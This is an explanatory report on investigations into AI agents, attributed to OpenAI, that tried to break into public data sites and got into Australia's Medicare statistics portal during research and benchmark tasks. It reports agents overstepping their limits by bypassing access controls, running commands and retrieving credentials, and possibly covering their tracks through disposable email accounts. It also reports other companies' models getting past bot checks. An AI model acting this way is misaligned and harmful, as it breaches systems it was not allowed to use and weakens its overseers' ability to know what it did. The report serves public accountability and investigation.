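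Grading matters because the collection is bound to include some innocent scans. Suppose ordinary users submitted three million scans during the period, and one in 500 resembled an agent's. Then 6,000 of the 30,000 scans would be innocent. Outsiders can't measure the real share without a sample of scans for which they know who submitted each one.

Cable and colleagues also found that agents had tried to hack three public data providers after failing to get figures by normal means: the University of New Mexico's digital library on 25 and 26 May, the statistics site Data USA on 28 May, and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare (AIHW) on 20 and 21 June. There were few attempts, and none appeared to succeed. The researchers linked the Data USA and AIHW attempts directly to the DseWiki agents, based on shared targets, tactics and timing. They did not make this link for the library attempt,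 although it fell in the same weeks.

The link is especially strong for AIHW. *Rogue Agents Investigation* (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a DseWiki page from 21 June containing a request for AIHW's exact prescription figures for local areas in the state of Victoria. The page matches the hacking attempt in subject and date. The match is looser for Data USA, because the DseWiki page about it dates from 19 June, three weeks after the attempt there.

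Targets, tactics and timing could all match for the same reason, so they are not three independent clues. If two companies ran the same new test on similar models, their agents might look for the same data and try the same shortcuts in the same weeks. A shared test is harder to square with how the activity ended. Cable and colleagues report that the elaborate scans collapsed on the same day as the wiki activity, and two unrelated operators would have had little reason to stop together.

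### Degrees of attribution

A week later, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) added evidence from a Portuguese web archive that saves pages at a user's request. On 17 June, agents had sent more than 200,000 requests for school statistics to a US Department of Education website, including a crude hacking attempt that failed. More than 10,000 of the requests had a tag that began with "oai".

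Nearly all the tagged requests (99.6%) used codes that fit one question in DeepSearchQA, a public test from Google. The question is which of four states had the most school counsellors relative to the number of students reported as victims of race-related harassment or bullying. This match is very good evidence of what the agents were trying to do, but poorer evidence of who ran them, because any company can use a public test. The tag suggests OpenAI, and nobody had an obvious reason to fake one in June, but the sender chose the tag, as with an account name.

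In the same archive, Cable and colleagues found 899 requests for Canadian divorce records from 1905 to 1911, including 13 apparent hacking attempts. The tactics resembled those of agents the researchers had attributed to OpenAI, but they did not confidently attribute these requests to the company.

| Activity | Evidence of who ran the agents | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Messages on DseWiki | Account names, visits from OpenAI addresses, sudden stop | OpenAI confirmed it |
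| Attempts on AIHW and Data USA | Same targets, tactics and period as the DseWiki agents | Linked to the DseWiki agents |
| Requests to the US Department of Education | "oai" tags | Suggests OpenAI |
| Attempt on the New Mexico library | Similar tactics in the same weeks | Not directly linked |
| Requests to the Canadian archive | Similar tactics and similarly obscure data | Not confidently attributed |
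| Later searches of historical newspapers | Same link scanner | Model and operator unknown |

The last row comes from Transluce's *Incident Investigations*, a list of findings that includes posts by volunteers. Another entry marked "model and operator unknown" describes agents that used public web services to analyse a recording by the jazz pianist Erroll Garner, apparently to answer a question from Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used test of AI models. Neither case had an equivalent of the visits to DseWiki, and nobody had confirmed running the agents.

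A third entry on the list reports that MiniMax models, GLM models and Grok 4.5, none of them made by OpenAI, tried to get past a US government website's registration and bot checks during benchmark runs. If models from several companies work around restrictions when they cannot find an answer, this behaviour is weak evidence of who runs an agent. After September, investigators also had to consider that similar behaviour by other agents could easily be attributed to OpenAI, because its agents were the best known.

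### Records that no longer exist

Majid and colleagues at Asymmetric Security, a digital forensics company, spent 48 hours studying public records of the same activity. They found that agents had reached several organisations' staging sites, where staff test changes before publishing them. As far as the investigators knew, all the data the agents obtained there was public. Smalley (2026), in *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites*, reports that the activity involved 55 organisations' websites between March and 20 September. OpenAI replied that much of this was routine research using public information. No outside expert had confirmed the findings when Smalley wrote on 1 October.

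Majid and colleagues could not rule out access to sensitive data, because some of the agents' methods had left records erased or inaccessible. For example, agents had tried to open accounts with disposable email services. Once such a service deletes a mailbox, nobody can use it to find out what an agent received. Pippa Thompson, a co-founder of Asymmetric, told the Financial Times that the agents might have been covering their tracks deliberately. An agent's reasoning might show this, but the missing records cannot, because a disposable service deletes mail whatever its user intended.

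The surviving records are also a biased sample. Agents often turned to outside services because they could not get the data directly. If an agent breaks into a website without using one, the only records may be in the website's own log and the agent's transcript. Cable and colleagues' finding therefore applies only to the attempts they could see, and they warn that they cannot rule out successful attempts through private scans or other routes.

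### Australia's disclosure

On the day Transluce published its first study, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access to a government website in June. Telecompaper's *Australia launches probe after OpenAI AI agent accessed govt portal* reports that the agent had reached public and non-public files on a portal for statistics from Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Albanese said there was no evidence that it had accessed personal information. The government later responded to the breach by announcing plans for an AI safety regulator, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026).

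Cable and colleagues thought that the announcement probably overlapped with the AIHW attempts they had found, but documents that the government later tabled in parliament suggest that the two cases were separate. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) recounts that an agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from AIHW, then turned to the Medicare portal, which another agency, Services Australia, runs. It broke in between about four and five in the morning on 19 June, Australian time, which was still 18 June in UTC, the time zone of Transluce's data. The attempts in that data began on 20 June, more than a day later, and may not even include the failed AIHW attempt that preceded the breach.

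The events probably had a common origin. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) summarises OpenAI's explanation that the model was researching government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. The DseWiki page of 21 June contained a request for prescription figures for local areas in the same state, so several agents were probably working on the same question or similar ones. Transluce saw some of them fail at AIHW, while at least one got into the Medicare portal. The two findings do not conflict, but Bot Mutiny notes that nobody has established a link between them.

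OpenAI listed four Australian systems that its models had accessed. One was the Medicare portal. Another was AIHW, where OpenAI said the agents had retrieved apparently public statistics and failed to bypass access controls. This agrees with what Transluce saw. The other two were a New South Wales crime-mapping tool, which returned configuration details and logs, and a Victorian health department system, for which agents had found an exposed access key. OpenAI said the agents had not accessed individual records on any of the four.

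In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and acknowledged that its models had accessed government websites without authorisation. On 10 September, OpenAI had told Services Australia by email that it had no evidence the model had accessed credentials in the Medicare incident, but Bot Mutiny's summary of the apology, published 18 days later, lists credentials among the things the model had retrieved. OpenAI may have learned more in the meantime, but outsiders couldn't check either version because neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's activity logs.

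The news site The Record tried to check the story using archived copies of the portal. It found that an upgrade in March 2025 had enabled guest access, and that the portal's code sent queries through this route. The agent might therefore have only used the portal as intended, and the files it was said to have written might have been charts that the portal generated automatically. The challenge was reasonable, but it came before OpenAI added that the model had run commands and retrieved credentials. Services Australia staff had also confirmed a vulnerability on 15 September. Archived pages can show how a portal worked, but not which commands an agent sent to it.

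### What the operator had to find

No outside investigator had reported the Medicare breach before Albanese did. OpenAI found it by reviewing what Information Age describes as billions of evaluation and training runs, and recorded it internally by 12 August. OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The agency read the email the next day and only then began to investigate, although its own server had been the target.

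Outside work was still necessary despite OpenAI's review. The company had not publicly disclosed the wiki before the researchers did, and Transluce's study moved the earliest well-supported evidence of this kind of activity back to 6 March, about two months before the known incidents. The outside work also changed the likely explanation. The agents on DseWiki and in Transluce's data had ordinary research tasks, yet some tried to hack websites when they could not find an answer. In the Hugging Face intrusion, the agents' behaviour could be blamed on a test that had told them to hack.

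An operator's silence is weak evidence that nothing else happened. OpenAI told AIHW about the activity there only on 24 September, after Albanese's announcement, and explained that the activity had not met the company's thresholds for disclosure. OpenAI did not say in its apology what those thresholds were. An outsider who finds a trace that OpenAI has not mentioned therefore can't tell whether the company missed it, is still investigating it, or considers it too minor to report.

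Public records also don't show what the agents were trying to do. In the 40 seconds before the hacking attempt on the Department of Education's website, somebody sent a series of requests with strange codes in place of a state's number. These requests could have been early attempts to break in or harmless guesses at how the site numbered its states. Cable and colleagues write that they cannot tell which without the agents' reasoning.

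The operator would also have to explain how so many agents came to use the same little-known wiki. Willison suggests that training may have rewarded early agents that used it, so that later ones knew about it from the start. Transluce's data fit this idea, since the agents seem to have moved from simple look-ups in November to elaborate workarounds in March and hacking attempts in May. Cable and colleagues caution that this does not prove it. OpenAI could test the idea by searching its transcripts for the first mention of the wiki's address. If later agents went straight there without reading about it during their runs, they had probably learned the address in training. If each had found it through a search or another agent's note, training would not be needed to explain the choice.
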